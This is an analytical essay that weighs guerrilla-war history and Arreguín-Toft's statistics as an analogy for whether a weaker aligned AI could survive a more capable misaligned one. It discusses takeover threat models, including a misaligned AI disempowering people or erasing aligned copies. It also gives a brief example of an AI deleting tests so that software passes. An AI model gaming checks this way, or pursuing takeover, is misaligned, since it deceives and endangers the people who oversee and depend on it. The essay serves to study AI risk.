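# Weaker sides winning asymmetric wars as evidence that a less capable defender can survive

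## The claim and the terms it depends on

An asymmetric war is fought between two sides of very unequal strength. The stronger side usually wins, but France and then the United States famously lost in Vietnam, and political scientists have spent half a century trying to explain such exceptions. Their findings may bear on a problem in artificial intelligence. Many researchers worry that developers will build a powerful AI system whose goals clash with human interests while the AI systems that people can trust are less capable. Guerrillas have outlasted great powers, so perhaps a trusted AI could outlast a more capable one that threatens people.

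Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Weaker sides have often won wars against much stronger ones.
2. Inferiority in strength therefore need not be fatal.
3. A trustworthy AI that trails a hostile one would be in the position of the weaker side.
4. The trustworthy AI might therefore survive.

Nobody appears to have published the argument in full. Its first step has good evidence. The second holds if it claims only that weakness is not always fatal, since a single weak side that won is enough to show that. The third is less secure because a side can be weaker in soldiers, in money or in intelligence, and these are different handicaps. In the fourth, "might survive" could mean anything from a bare possibility to a good chance.

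The best-known evidence for the first step is a count of wars in *How the Weak Win Wars*, by the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft. By his count, the weaker side won 11.8 percent of asymmetric wars from 1800 to 1849 and 51.2 percent from 1950 to 1999.

### The basic terms

Arreguín-Toft measures a side's strength as *material power*, which is its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces. He counts a war as an *asymmetric war* if the strong side's material power, halved to allow for its other commitments, is still at least five times the weak side's. Suppose a country of 32 million people with 320,000 soldiers fights a neighbour of 10 million with 100,000. The larger country has 3.2 times the people and 3.2 times the soldiers, which gives it a little over ten times the material power, so the war just qualifies. The category therefore includes some fairly ordinary mismatches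 as well as extreme ones.

A side is "strong" or "weak" only in relation to a particular opponent. The article *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) gives the example of Italy in 1935, which was weak compared with Nazi Germany and strong compared with Ethiopia. The labels don't indicate which side had the cleverer generals, and that omission matters a good deal when the strong side is an AI.

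An *aligned AI* reliably acts on the intentions of the people it serves. A *misaligned AI* pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Suppose a programmer asks an AI system to make some software pass its tests. An aligned system would fix the software or report that it can't, while a misaligned one might delete the tests. This example is fairly harmless, but the worry is about systems with far more ability and freedom to act. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that an advanced artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, is likely to be misaligned, and that people may discover this only after deploying it.

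*Capability lag* is how far one AI system trails another, measured in months or as a ratio on some task. If the leading system can finish jobs that take a skilled person sixteen hours, and the trailing system can finish only four-hour jobs, the ratio is four to one. If the length of job that the best systems can finish doubles every six months, that ratio equals a lag of one year. When progress speeds up, the ratio grows even if the lag in months stays the same.

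A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all opponents. In the blog series *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale observes that much thinking about AI policy assumes that whoever has a sufficiently more advanced AI could use it to disempower everyone else. How large a lead is sufficient is hard to determine and depends on the circumstances. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, points out that a technology that would have brought world domination in the year 1000 might not do so today. Machine guns would be an example. The entry also says that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction. An attacker could therefore fall well short of ruling the world and still be able to wipe out a weak defender.

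### Three things that "winning" can mean

A weak side can defeat its opponent outright, as Mao Zedong's communists did when they conquered China. It can also make the opponent give up and leave, or simply continue to exist. A table of wars won and lost does not distinguish these outcomes, and in most of the famous weak-side victories, the opponent left.

The Algerian independence movement won its war without winning on the battlefield. French troops destroyed its network in Algiers, and it never regained the military initiative, but France abandoned the war within four years. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, used Algeria and Vietnam to argue that insurgents in asymmetric wars succeed by wearing down the opponent's political ability to keep fighting. The insurgents in those two wars had no other way to win, because they could not invade France or the United States.

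Mack thought it easier to explain why the insurgents were not defeated than why the great power withdrew. He also quoted Henry Kissinger's 1969 line, "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose." Kissinger equated survival with victory, but a side can survive for decades without winning anything. Survival amounts to victory only when the opponent eventually tires and has somewhere else to go.

An aligned AI only needs to survive, which here means that it can keep working and the people it serves stay alive. It doesn't need to destroy the misaligned AI or make it surrender. There are two reasons to doubt that survival is a much easier goal than winning a war.

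Survival has to include staying aligned. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI that starts out aligned may not stay that way, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems. A defender that kept running but took on its enemy's goals, or dropped its own to keep up, would not have survived in the sense that matters to anyone depending on it.

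The other reason is that a defeat might be permanent. Peoples who lose wars usually survive to fight again. Mack notes that France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of only fifteen thousand. After 1946 the Vietnamese took up arms, and by 1954 they had forced out a French force of nearly two hundred thousand. If a misaligned AI erased or retrained every copy of an aligned one, and killed or permanently disempowered the people who could build another, the losing side could not fight again.

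If a single loss is fatal, the odds of surviving every attack matter more than the odds of surviving any one of them. A defender that survives each attack with probability *p* survives *n* independent attacks with probability *pⁿ*. With a 99 percent chance of surviving each attack, it has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred. At the late twentieth century's win rate of 51.2 percent, a weak side would win five wars in a row about 3.5 percent of the time. Real attacks are not independent, because both sides can learn from earlier ones, so these figures only illustrate how fast the odds fall. The win rate also somewhat understates a defender's chance of survival, because many weak sides lost their wars and went on existing.

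Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an attacker on critical infrastructure needs to find only one overlooked weakness in the software, while the defender has to patch every one, and some systems go years or decades without repairs. Writers on security call the relative advantage of attackers and defenders the offence-defence balance, and AI can shift it either way. For example, a tool that finds software flaws helps both the people who want to fix them and the people who want to exploit them (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

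*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) calculates that the likelihood of at least one breach across many attacks is sensitive to how fast the defence works relative to the offence. If the defenders lose some of their speed advantage, they have to add defences in proportion. But they can also slow everything down by requiring human approval for risky actions, throttling file transfers or locking accounts, which a purely military comparison would miss. Attackers also often choose to move slowly to avoid setting off alarms. So a defender that thinks more slowly than its attacker may still be fast enough, at least where it controls the system under attack.

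A weak side might also survive without fighting. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* argues that misalignment and a vast gap in strength do not by themselves guarantee catastrophe, and examines the conditions under which people could avoid it, starting with a case in which they can credibly punish the AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) is more pessimistic about bargains, arguing that they generally work when both parties gain enough from them, and that an AI able to do what people do might have little to gain. It instead compares AI to invasive species, which compete with native species for the same niche. Unlike the guerrilla war analogy, this comparison suggests that the weaker side may not survive.

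### Four candidate causes, and the test for a good analogy

Explanations of weak-side victories keep returning to four causes.

- **Strategy mismatch.** This is Arreguín-Toft's own explanation. A direct approach tries to destroy the opponent's armed forces; an indirect approach tries to destroy its will to fight. When an army looking for battles meets guerrillas who avoid them, much of its extra strength has nothing to hit.
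- **Terrain and concealment.** Mountains, forests or a crowded city can give the weak side a sanctuary, a place where the enemy cannot easily find or attack it. A border region under a friendly government can do the same job.
- **Staying power.** The weak side may be able to bear costs for longer than the strong side is willing to, often because it has more at stake.
- **Outside support.** Allies can send weapons, food and replacements, as North Vietnam did along the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

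These factors are linked. In Arreguín-Toft's account, a guerrilla strategy requires both a sanctuary and a population willing to supply information, provisions and recruits, so a defender with nowhere to hide could not expect to succeed by copying it.

Whether any of the four could help a lagging AI is a question about analogy, and philosophers have worked out what separates good analogies from bad ones. Counting the features that two cases share doesn't work, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple life exists on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than Mars was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold counts against life, so the analogy gives weaker support for life on Mars today, even though the match is closer.

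The simplest version of the AI argument makes this mistake. It relies on the most obvious similarity between guerrillas and a lagging AI, which is that both are weaker than their opponents. But the guerrillas won despite being weaker, so this similarity is no reason to hope that a lagging AI would survive.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that, in an argument by analogy, the features two cases share must be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and the cases must not differ in anything essential to that connection. In Paul Bartha's later version, one first identifies what connects the shared features to the result in the known case, then asks whether the same connection could hold in the new case or whether some critical difference breaks it. Applied to war, this means that the cause that saved the weak side in the old cases must be present, and able to work, in the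 new one.

Hesse's demand for a known cause may be too strict for science in general. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He thought so because lightning and laboratory electricity agreed in twelve other respects, though he had no causal theory linking those respects to the thirteenth. His guess was still reasonable, but he could add "Let the experiment be made." No one can safely stage a war between a superhuman AI and a weaker one, so a stricter standard makes sense there.

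Guerrillas and software can differ in some ways without weakening the analogy. In *A causal approach to analogy*, Pietsch develops the idea that a predictive analogy holds when the differences between the two cases are causally irrelevant to the prediction. Researchers test drugs on mice on this basis, though mice differ from people in many ways. An AI's lack of a body may not affect whether it can hide, but it would matter very much if an enemy could search every computer on a network in an afternoon.

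The 51.2 percent figure is an average over wars in which the causes that help the weaker side were sometimes present and sometimes missing. An AI conflict is not a random draw from those wars, so the test also rules out treating the figure as a forecast.

Arreguín-Toft describes one difference that would certainly matter. Guerrillas cannot defend fixed places, so they leave their farms, families and towns within the enemy's reach. They can bear the losses when the enemy holds back, but the strategy becomes "prohibitively expensive" when an invader shows no restraint or has come to destroy the population. An aligned AI fighting this way would leave the people it serves within the misaligned AI's reach.

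## Guerrilla doctrine, concealment and resolve, 1938 to 1975

People who had to fight much stronger armies worked out how to survive them long before political scientists began counting asymmetric wars. Mao Zedong wrote the best-known account, *On Protracted War* (1938), during Japan's invasion of China. Japan had attacked in July 1937 and within a year had taken Beijing, Shanghai and Nanjing. Mao argued that China would win, but that it would take years. He disagreed both with the many Chinese who thought their country would lose because its weapons were worse and with those who expected to win within months, perhaps with the help of Soviet troops.

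### Mao's protracted war

Mao accepted that Japan had the better army, the stronger economy and the better organised state. But Japan was a fairly small country, short of men and money, and it had other enemies. China was huge and populous and could expect more help from abroad. These advantages would matter little at first but more as the war went on, so China's most urgent task was to preserve an army long enough to benefit from them.

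In its earlier war against China's Nationalist government, the communists' Red Army had a slogan about when to fight. In the version in Facts and Details' *Mao Zedong and Guerilla Tactics*, the soldiers retreat when the enemy advances, harass him when he camps and attack when he tries to avoid battle. Mao applied similar rules to a whole country, arguing that Chinese forces should fight where they were sure of winning, avoid battle where they weren't, and never stake the nation on a single engagement. They should give up land to gain time if necessary, as Russia did before it defeated Napoleon. Mao compared risking everything on one battle to a gambler betting all his money on one throw and being unable to play again if he lost.

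Mao thought China would repeat the mistake of Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, if it massed its forces on a narrow front and tried to hold it. Italy had conquered Abyssinia in 1936. According to Mack, Mao also looked to Omdurman, where a British-led army destroyed a Sudanese one in 1898, and concluded that people with inferior weapons always lost when they fought modern armies on those armies' terms.

Mao expected the war with Japan to pass through three stages.

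In the first stage, Japan attacks and China retreats. Most of the fighting is mobile warfare, in which regular troops move quickly over a wide area, gather against an isolated enemy column and scatter again. Guerrillas work behind the Japanese lines. Mao reckoned that Japan would need at least fifty divisions, or about 1.5 million men, to take and link up Guangzhou, Wuhan and Lanzhou. Japan had begun with about a dozen divisions and had since increased them to thirty. Every city it took would need a garrison, leaving fewer soldiers to advance.

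The second stage is a stalemate. Japan has no more troops to spare and tries to hold the territory it has, and guerrilla warfare becomes the main form of fighting. Mao had already called for countless bases behind the enemy's lines, so that the Japanese would have to fight in many places at once and wear themselves out. He expected this stage to be long and very painful, and to decide the war regardless of which cities China had lost by then. If the guerrillas did well, Japan might keep only a third of the territory it had occupied.

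In the third stage China counter-attacks, mainly with regular troops, who now also storm fixed positions. By then China has grown stronger and Japan weaker. Even so, Mao thought China would also need foreign help and political change inside Japan to win.

In his short 1937 book *On Guerrilla Warfare*, Mao called guerrilla strategy auxiliary to orthodox methods. He thought China needed it only because the country was both weak and vast. He therefore saw guerrilla war as a way to survive until a regular army could win.

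Mao also argued that weakness alone doesn't make a war long, since strong countries often swallow weak ones. He wrote that trading land for time would not work in a country with little land, and would hardly work in one that was politically very backward. Abyssinia had been small as well as weak, and it had fought alone. Mao's argument therefore gives little reason to expect a weak side to survive if it has no room to retreat and no prospect of help.

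Mao's forecast was about half right. The Japanese advance stalled, and Japan never conquered China. But the Chinese counter-offensive, which he had imagined reaching the Korean border, never came. Japan surrendered in 1945 after the United States had destroyed its navy and bombed its cities, and after the Soviet Union had invaded Manchuria. Outside powers contributed much more to Japan's defeat than Mao had planned for. His lectures were also meant to keep people fighting, so the confidence he expressed in them is weak evidence.

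In their introduction to Mao's *Problems of Strategy in Guerrilla War Against Japan* (1938), the editors credit his strategy with the growth of the Chinese communist armies from just over 40,000 men in 1937 to a million in 1945. The editors were not neutral, and Nationalist armies fought most of the big battles against Japan. Still, the communists were far less weak when they fought the Nationalists again than they had been eight years earlier. Growing strong during a war is different from winning while weak, and Arreguín-Toft excludes from his study the few wars in which the balance of forces moved dramatically towards equality.

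### How much concealment is worth

Mao explained why a weak army should avoid giving the enemy a target, but he didn't try to calculate how much this would help. Deitchman (1962), who worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, tried to do so in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*. He adapted equations that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester had devised by 1916 to describe air warfare.

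*A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) compares two versions of Lanchester's model, one for aimed fire and one for unaimed fire. In aimed fire, soldiers can see their enemies and shoot them one after another, so the enemy's losses depend only on how many soldiers are shooting and how good they are. Soldiers who can't see their enemies shoot into the area where they think the enemies are, and losses then also depend on how many people are there to hit. If twice as many people are hiding in the same wood, a random shot is twice as likely to hit someone.

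Deitchman used a different version for each side. Guerrillas in an ambush can see the regular soldiers on the road, while the regulars can only fire back into the trees. Let *x* be the number of guerrillas and *y* the number of regulars. Then:

- guerrillas lost per day = *a* · *x* · *y*
- regulars lost per day = *b* · *x*

Here *b* is the number of regulars that one guerrilla puts out of action per day, and *a* measures how well the regulars' blind fire works. The value of *a* is small if the guerrillas spread out over a lot of ground, and it rises if the regulars search better or use weapons that hit a wider area.

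To find out who wins, divide the first rate by the second. The *x* cancels out, which leaves (*a*/*b*) · *y* guerrillas lost for every regular lost. As the number of regulars falls, this exchange rate improves for the guerrillas. Adding up the guerrillas' losses while the regulars go from their starting number, *y*₀, down to zero gives a total of (*a*/2*b*) · *y*₀². The guerrillas win if their own starting number, *x*₀, is larger than that. Multiplying both sides by *b* gives the usual form of the condition:

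*b* · *x*₀ > (*a*/2) · *y*₀²

As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 regulars, *b* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.00001. The right-hand side is 0.000005 × 1,000,000, which is 5. The guerrillas break even when 0.1 · *x*₀ is also 5, so 50 hidden guerrillas are an even match for the 1,000 regulars. At the start, the guerrillas lose one fighter every two days, while the regulars lose five a day.

If the regulars become ten times better at searching, *a* rises to 0.0001 and the guerrillas need 500 fighters to break even. If both sides are in the open and equally lethal, the guerrillas need 1,000, as many as the regulars. Each guerrilla is equally deadly in all three cases, so the difference between 50 and 1,000 comes entirely from how well the regulars can find and hit them.

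The number of regulars is squared in the formula, so hiding helps less in bigger battles. With the original figures, the guerrillas need 200 fighters against 2,000 regulars, a tenth of the enemy's number instead of a twentieth. Against 500 regulars, 13 are enough. Guerrillas therefore gain by catching the enemy in small groups, and Mao's scattered bases would have forced the Japanese to split up this way. Deitchman concluded that the regulars could win too if they chose the right weapons, countertactics and group sizes. But recent successful campaigns against guerrillas had needed far more soldiers than the guerrillas had, and he thought that ratio would be extremely difficult to reduce.

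The model is very simple. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) describes the standard Lanchester setting as two isolated forces without reinforcements, and lists weather, bad judgement, equipment failures, intelligence and luck among the factors that can change the course of real fighting. Deitchman's two equations also leave out civilians, and they don't account for fighters surrendering, running away or getting tired of fighting. Some later work is meant to address the omission of civilians, including *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (2025), which deals with collateral damage.

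Another problem is that the guerrillas in the model stay equally well hidden throughout. Suppose 100 guerrillas, twice the break-even number, attack the 1,000 regulars. After ten days, about 91 guerrillas and 905 regulars are left, and the guerrillas are on course to win. Then the regulars discover where they are and start aiming. If each regular is now as deadly as a guerrilla, all the guerrillas are gone about a day later. Concealment can make up for a very large disadvantage in numbers, but a weak side that relies on it may be destroyed quickly once it is found.

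The most important omission for explaining whole wars is what happens after the battle. A great power that loses 1,000 regulars to guerrillas can send another 1,000.

### Mack's theory of resolve

At the height of the Vietnam War, the United States had only about a quarter of one percent of its population fighting there. It could have raised another army if it had lost one in the field. Mack therefore argued that the limits on how many troops such a country sends are political, so its defeat has to be political too.

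His explanation is a chain with three links.

The insurgents have more at stake than the great power because they are weaker. Only the great power can invade, so the insurgents are fighting for survival, while the great power could lose and carry on much as before. Mack called the war "total" for the insurgents and "limited" for the great power.

**Unequal stakes make the strong side politically vulnerable.** Winning comes first in a total war, but a limited war has to compete with everything else people want from their government. As taxes rise and perhaps a draft begins, people ask what the sacrifices are for. Soldiers become less willing to risk their lives, and the public judges the army's methods more harshly. Mack compared the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, which he thought had caused no moral outrage in Britain, with the bombing of civilians in Vietnam, which met with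 widespread protest. He exaggerated, since a few people in Parliament did object to the bombing of German cities. But his explanation that people ask fewer questions about how their country fights when they think its survival is at stake is plausible.

**The strong side is politically vulnerable, so it gives up the war before it loses militarily.** Quarrels about the war add to its burden by getting in the way of everything else the government wants to do, and the faction that wants to leave eventually wins. Until then, the insurgents have to keep inflicting losses, avoid destruction, and make sure everyone can see they are undefeated.

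Mack thought the Vietnam War had two fronts. The fighting in the forests and mountains of Indochina was bloody and indecisive, and the struggle within American politics and society settled the outcome. His clearest example is the Tet offensive of 1968, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam. American commanders could call it a dramatic defeat for the communists based on the number of dead. But it led President Lyndon Johnson not to stand for another term, and when the military asked for 200,000 more men, the government refused such a request for the first time. By the last years of the war, there were mutinies and widespread desertion among American troops, and some soldiers murdered officers who were too keen to send them on dangerous patrols. Some senior officers wanted to leave Vietnam before morale collapsed completely.

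France had been through something similar in 1954, when Vietnamese forces destroyed a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Only three percent of the French troops in Indochina were involved, yet the shock ended the French government's ability to continue the war. The United States was paying most of the war's costs, so lack of money can't have been the main reason France stopped fighting.

Guerrillas can also force the strong side to choose between spreading its troops out to control territory, which leaves each group small enough to attack, and concentrating them, which leaves other areas unguarded. It can escape this choice by sending many more troops, but that raises the cost of the war and strengthens the opposition at home. Withdrawing some troops would calm the opposition but spread the rest even more thinly. This dilemma connects Mack's theory to Deitchman's arithmetic, in which small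 groups of regulars were the easiest to beat.

Mack argued that a long limited war would divide closed political systems as well as democracies, because factions within a ruling elite also compete over resources. But his examples of defeated great powers were mostly democracies, so he may have found a weakness specific to democracy. He agreed that opposition to a war has more trouble forming in a closed system. The Soviet Union easily crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968, but Mack noted that it had important security interests in both countries and put down local resistance too quickly for opposition at home to build up.

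Events in Portugal, a dictatorship fighting to keep its African colonies, tested Mack's argument. He had finished most of his article, including a passage on disagreements within the Portuguese elite, when a military coup overthrew the regime in April 1974. The new government soon stopped insisting on keeping the colonies. Mack was less accurate about Northern Ireland. He wrote that the only questions left for Britain were when and how to withdraw, but half a century later Northern Ireland is still part of the United Kingdom.

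He might have taken a warning from his own theory, which held that a large settler population impedes withdrawal because its own survival is at stake. He expected Northern Ireland's Protestant majority to resist a British departure for this reason. Settlers who break away and run the country themselves, as white Rhodesians did, can be a more formidable enemy than the great power that once protected them, because almost nothing restrains their use of force. Whether a misaligned AI would ever give up is a separate question.

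Mack's evidence is also biased because it comes mostly from wars that the strong side lost. He found that every war the insurgents won had deeply divided the strong side's society. To know how dangerous such divisions are, one would also need to know how often a divided country fights on and wins. Mack thought there were too few wars of this type for statistical tests, and he presented his ideas as a framework for case studies, not as a predictive model.

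### Arreguín-Toft's objections

Arreguín-Toft agreed that Mack's account seems to explain Vietnam well. He doubted that it worked in general, and he gave three reasons.

Strong states often behave as if their survival were at stake when it isn't. Britain went to war in 1899 against two small republics in southern Africa that could not have threatened London. But the British government believed the empire depended on India, India on the sea route around the Cape of Good Hope, and the route on control of the Cape Colony, which bordered the republics. The United States reasoned similarly about Vietnam. It saw itself as the leader of the free world and feared that one defeat would lead to others. A state can also become more determined after the fighting starts, as the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan.

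This weakens the first step of the argument, because a country's power doesn't tell you how much it will think it has at stake. It weakens the other steps less. Britain thought it had a great deal at stake and fought on until it won in 1902, which fits Mack's claim that a great power with important interests in a war would resist withdrawal more strongly. But once the stakes have to be worked out case by case, unequal power no longer explains the outcome.

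Arreguín-Toft next objected that Mack's theory depends on long wars, because political opposition takes time to build. Unequal stakes don't explain why some asymmetric wars drag on while others end quickly. Mack had suggested that guerrilla warfare prolongs wars, but Arreguín-Toft replied that weak sides don't always use it, and that some guerrillas lose quickly anyway. This is a serious gap in Mack's theory, because a weak side can be destroyed in the first month however much it cares about the outcome.

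The remaining objection is that weak sides won much more often in the late twentieth century than in the early nineteenth. If unequal power causes the strong side to lose interest, wars with similar inequalities of power should turn out much the same way in any period.

Mack never claimed that unequal stakes were enough, since the insurgents also had to avoid defeat. He noted that colonial armies in the late nineteenth century won quickly and met little opposition at home. His supporters could argue that if more weak sides later learned to avoid open battle, more wars would have lasted long enough for opposition to grow, and weak sides would have won more often even though the stakes were as unequal as before. But then the change in how weak sides fought explains the trend. Arreguín-Toft makes a related argument, though in his theory the result depends on the combination of both sides' strategies.

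He kept the part of Mack's theory he thought was strongest, which explains defeat by political vulnerability. He thought the theory was weakest where it derives a country's interests from its power. In his own theory, he tried to identify when political vulnerability decides a war.

The weak side's resolve has limits as well. American strategy in Vietnam was based on the assumption that North Vietnam would stop supporting the insurgency in the South after enough casualties, and officials argued bitterly about where that breaking point was. Arreguín-Toft thinks there may have been one. But Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, concluded in 1967 that reaching it would have meant virtual genocide. North Vietnam could bear enough losses to outlast an enemy unwilling to go that far.

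## Arreguín-Toft's count of wars and his theory of mismatched strategies, 2001 to 2005

Mack explained why a great power might give up on a long war, but not why some wars are long and others short. Arreguín-Toft offered an answer in a 2001 article, which he expanded into a book in 2005. He argued that the stronger side wins an asymmetric war quickly if both sides use the same kind of strategy, but that if their strategies differ, the war drags on and opposition has time to grow in the stronger side's country. He checked this idea against a list of nearly two hundred wars.

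### How he counted the wars

Most of the wars come from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on armed conflicts. To qualify as a war, a conflict had to average at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. Arreguín-Toft listed 197 asymmetric wars in his article and counted 200 in the book.

Arreguín-Toft measured power by population and armed forces because those figures go back far enough. National income might have been a better measure, but nobody kept such records before the 1920s. He counted everything each side could have used in the war, not only what it sent.

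Multiplying population by the size of the armed forces makes the gaps look very large. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops. The United States had about ten times as many of each, which gives it a hundred times the material power, or fifty times after halving. With allies included, Arreguín-Toft puts the ratio at about 53 to 1.

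The formula leaves out weapons, wealth and skill, so it can class the more capable side as the weak one. Arreguín-Toft doesn't say which side was the strong one in each war, but readers can often work it out from the result he records. He records the Six-Day War of 1967 as a loss for the strong side, and Israel won it, so Israel must have been the weak side. By the same reasoning, so was Japan when it beat China in 1895. In both wars a better-organised force beat a more numerous one. Neither is evidence that a less capable defender can survive, because the more capable side won.

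He counted a war as a loss for the strong side if it ended in stalemate or was still going on, so the Korean War is a weak-side win. This rule is a generous measure of victory but a more sensible measure of survival, since a side that fights to a draw still exists afterwards.

Arreguín-Toft's list, the best-known count of weak-side victories, includes the Chinese civil war of 1930 to 1935, which the communists lost, but not the war of 1946 to 1949, which they won. Mao's victory in that later war inspired many later guerrillas. It is probably missing because Arreguín-Toft excluded wars in which the two sides became much more equal.

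Arreguín-Toft gives these results in the book. The number of wins follows from his percentages.

| Period | Asymmetric wars | Weak-side wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 4 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 16 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 15 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 22 | 51.2% |

The first figure is based on only four wins: the Greek war of independence, the Texan revolt against Mexico, Egypt's first war with the Ottoman Empire in Syria, and the Afghan defeat of Britain in 1842. One or two more wins would have changed the percentage noticeably. But the difference between 4 wins in 34 wars and 22 in 43 is too large to be explained by chance, and Arreguín-Toft found the same upward trend when he divided the data into periods of five or ten years.

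Some of the results depend on when Arreguín-Toft stopped counting. The book's total of 200 wars includes the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, which he left out of the table because their period had barely begun. Weak sides won 28.5 percent of the 200 wars, or 57, and the table already contains 57 weak-side wins, so he must have counted both invasions as victories for the strong side, though the Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan in 2021. He may also have erred in the other direction by listing the Tamil rebellion in Sri Lanka as a weak-side win that ended in 1990, since the Sri Lankan army destroyed the main rebel group in 2009.

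### Four ways the strategies can meet

Arreguín-Toft reduced each side's choices to two. The strong side can attack the enemy's armed forces or use "barbarism", his term for systematic attacks on civilians and other violations of the laws of war. The weak side can defend its territory with an army or fight as guerrillas. He classes attacks on armed forces and defense with an army as direct strategies, and barbarism and guerrilla war as indirect ones.

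The German blitzkrieg counts as a direct strategy, despite its speed and surprise, because its target was the enemy's army. Tanks broke through a line and cut off the troops behind it.

| Strong side | Weak side | Expected winner |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the army | Defends with an army | Strong side |
| Attacks the army | Fights as guerrillas | Weak side |
| Attacks civilians | Defends with an army | Weak side |
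| Attacks civilians | Fights as guerrillas | Strong side |

When two armies fight each other, both sides roughly agree on what counts as defeat, and both see losing the main battle or the capital as a disaster. Nothing offsets the stronger side's advantage, so it should win quickly.

An army fighting guerrillas tends to kill bystanders, which brings the guerrillas more recruits. Arreguín-Toft expects the guerrillas' chances to improve as the war goes on, as long as they keep their sanctuary and the support of the population.

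A strong side that attacks civilians while the weak side still has an army in the field is trying to frighten its opponent into giving up. In the past this meant a siege or a blockade, and since the Second World War it has usually meant bombing. Such campaigns are slow and often have the opposite effect. German bombing, for example, did not persuade Britain to surrender in 1940. The strong side therefore wastes the advantage it would have had in an ordinary battle.

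Attacking civilians is more dangerous to guerrillas, because they depend on civilian support. A strong side can deport or imprison the people who supply them and destroy the places where they hide. From 1830 to 1859, Russia fought the Murids, Muslim fighters in the Caucasus who raided Russian forts and then retreated into the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually cut down the forests, brought up heavy guns and destroyed the mountain strongholds, and resistance soon collapsed.

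That example doesn't fit the theory neatly. Arreguín-Toft defines an indirect approach by its aim of breaking the enemy's will, but he says that attacks on civilians defeat guerrillas by destroying their *capacity* to fight, which by his own definition is the aim of a direct approach. Cutting down a forest isn't obviously an attack on anyone's will either. Whichever label is right, the Murids lost after almost thirty years because the Russians removed their hiding places.

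Guerrillas also risk misjudging how far their enemy will go. In March 1900, after the British had taken one of the Boer capitals in South Africa, the surviving Boer commanders met to decide whether to surrender. They were closely divided, and confidence that the British would behave decently tipped the decision towards fighting on as guerrillas. The British then put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, though the British had not intended those deaths. The Boers surrendered in 1902.

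Arreguín-Toft thinks delay hurts the strong side for two reasons. People expect a very powerful country to win quickly, so its leaders look incompetent when it doesn't, and they have to send more troops or explain why the war isn't over. The leaders may also try to save their own soldiers' lives by treating civilians more brutally. If the public finds out, opposition grows, and other countries may intervene.

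### What the tests found

The prediction held up fairly well. Strong sides won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, while weak sides won 63 percent of the wars in which the approaches differed. If strategy had no effect on the result, a difference this large would appear by chance less than one time in a thousand.

Arreguín-Toft recorded one pairing of strategies for each war, but some wars had several. Of 173 wars he classified, 134 had a single pairing throughout. In 29, the strategies changed over time, and he used the last pairing. In the other 10, different pairings ran side by side, and he used the one he judged most important. He also analyzed the pairings separately and found a wider gap between matched and mismatched strategies, with the weak side winning 23.1 percent of the matched pairings and 78.4 percent of the mismatched ones.

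Mismatched wars lasted 4.86 years on average, compared with 2.69 years for the others. This fits Arreguín-Toft's claim that mismatches cause delay, but it is weaker evidence that delay causes the strong side to lose, because good hiding places could both prolong a war and help the guerrillas win it. Long wars don't always favour the weak side either, since the Murids lost after holding out for 29 years. Arreguín-Toft classified wars by their last pairing of strategies, so the Murids' war counts as a same-approach one, and its 29 years are included in the average for wars that his theory predicts will be short.

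He also checked whether outside help could explain the result. Even without it, weak sides were about three times as likely to win wars with mismatched strategies as wars with matched ones.

Strong sides won eight of the mismatched wars. In two of them, Germany crushed revolts in its colonies of South West Africa, from 1904, and East Africa, from 1905. German forces killed much of the Herero population in the first and caused a devastating famine in the second. Any advantage the rebels gained from the mismatch didn't protect them from an enemy prepared to destroy their society.

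Arreguín-Toft accepted that his figures could show only a correlation between strategy and outcome, so he also studied individual wars in detail. The article examines Vietnam, which he chose because it was the best case for Mack's theory.

### Vietnam as four wars

Arreguín-Toft divides the American war in Vietnam into four contests that overlapped in time.

In March 1965 the United States began a bombing campaign called Rolling Thunder to hurt North Vietnam enough that it would stop supporting the guerrillas in the South. The North defended itself directly, with fighters, radar and anti-aircraft missiles. The two sides' strategies were mismatched, and the stronger side lost. The bombing went on until just before the American presidential election of 1968 without achieving its aim, and McNamara came to believe that it had no military value. The North Vietnamese feared and hated the bombing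 but never considered changing their aims because of it.

American troops also fought large battles against regular units of the North Vietnamese army and the Viet Cong, the communist forces in the South. Both sides used the same kind of strategy in these battles, and the stronger American side nearly always won through firepower. North Vietnamese commanders studied their defeats and told their troops to get so close to the Americans that artillery and aircraft could not fire without hitting both sides. They also moved more of their effort into guerrilla war.

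US Army units searched the South Vietnamese countryside for guerrillas to destroy. They relied heavily on bombs and shells, which killed many civilians and turned possible allies against them. In the northern provinces, the US Marines instead placed platoons in villages to fight alongside local volunteers, then gradually widened the area they patrolled. This worked militarily, but it was slow, and it made the South Vietnamese government look unable to protect its own people. The two sides' strategies were again mismatched, and the United States lost this part of the war.

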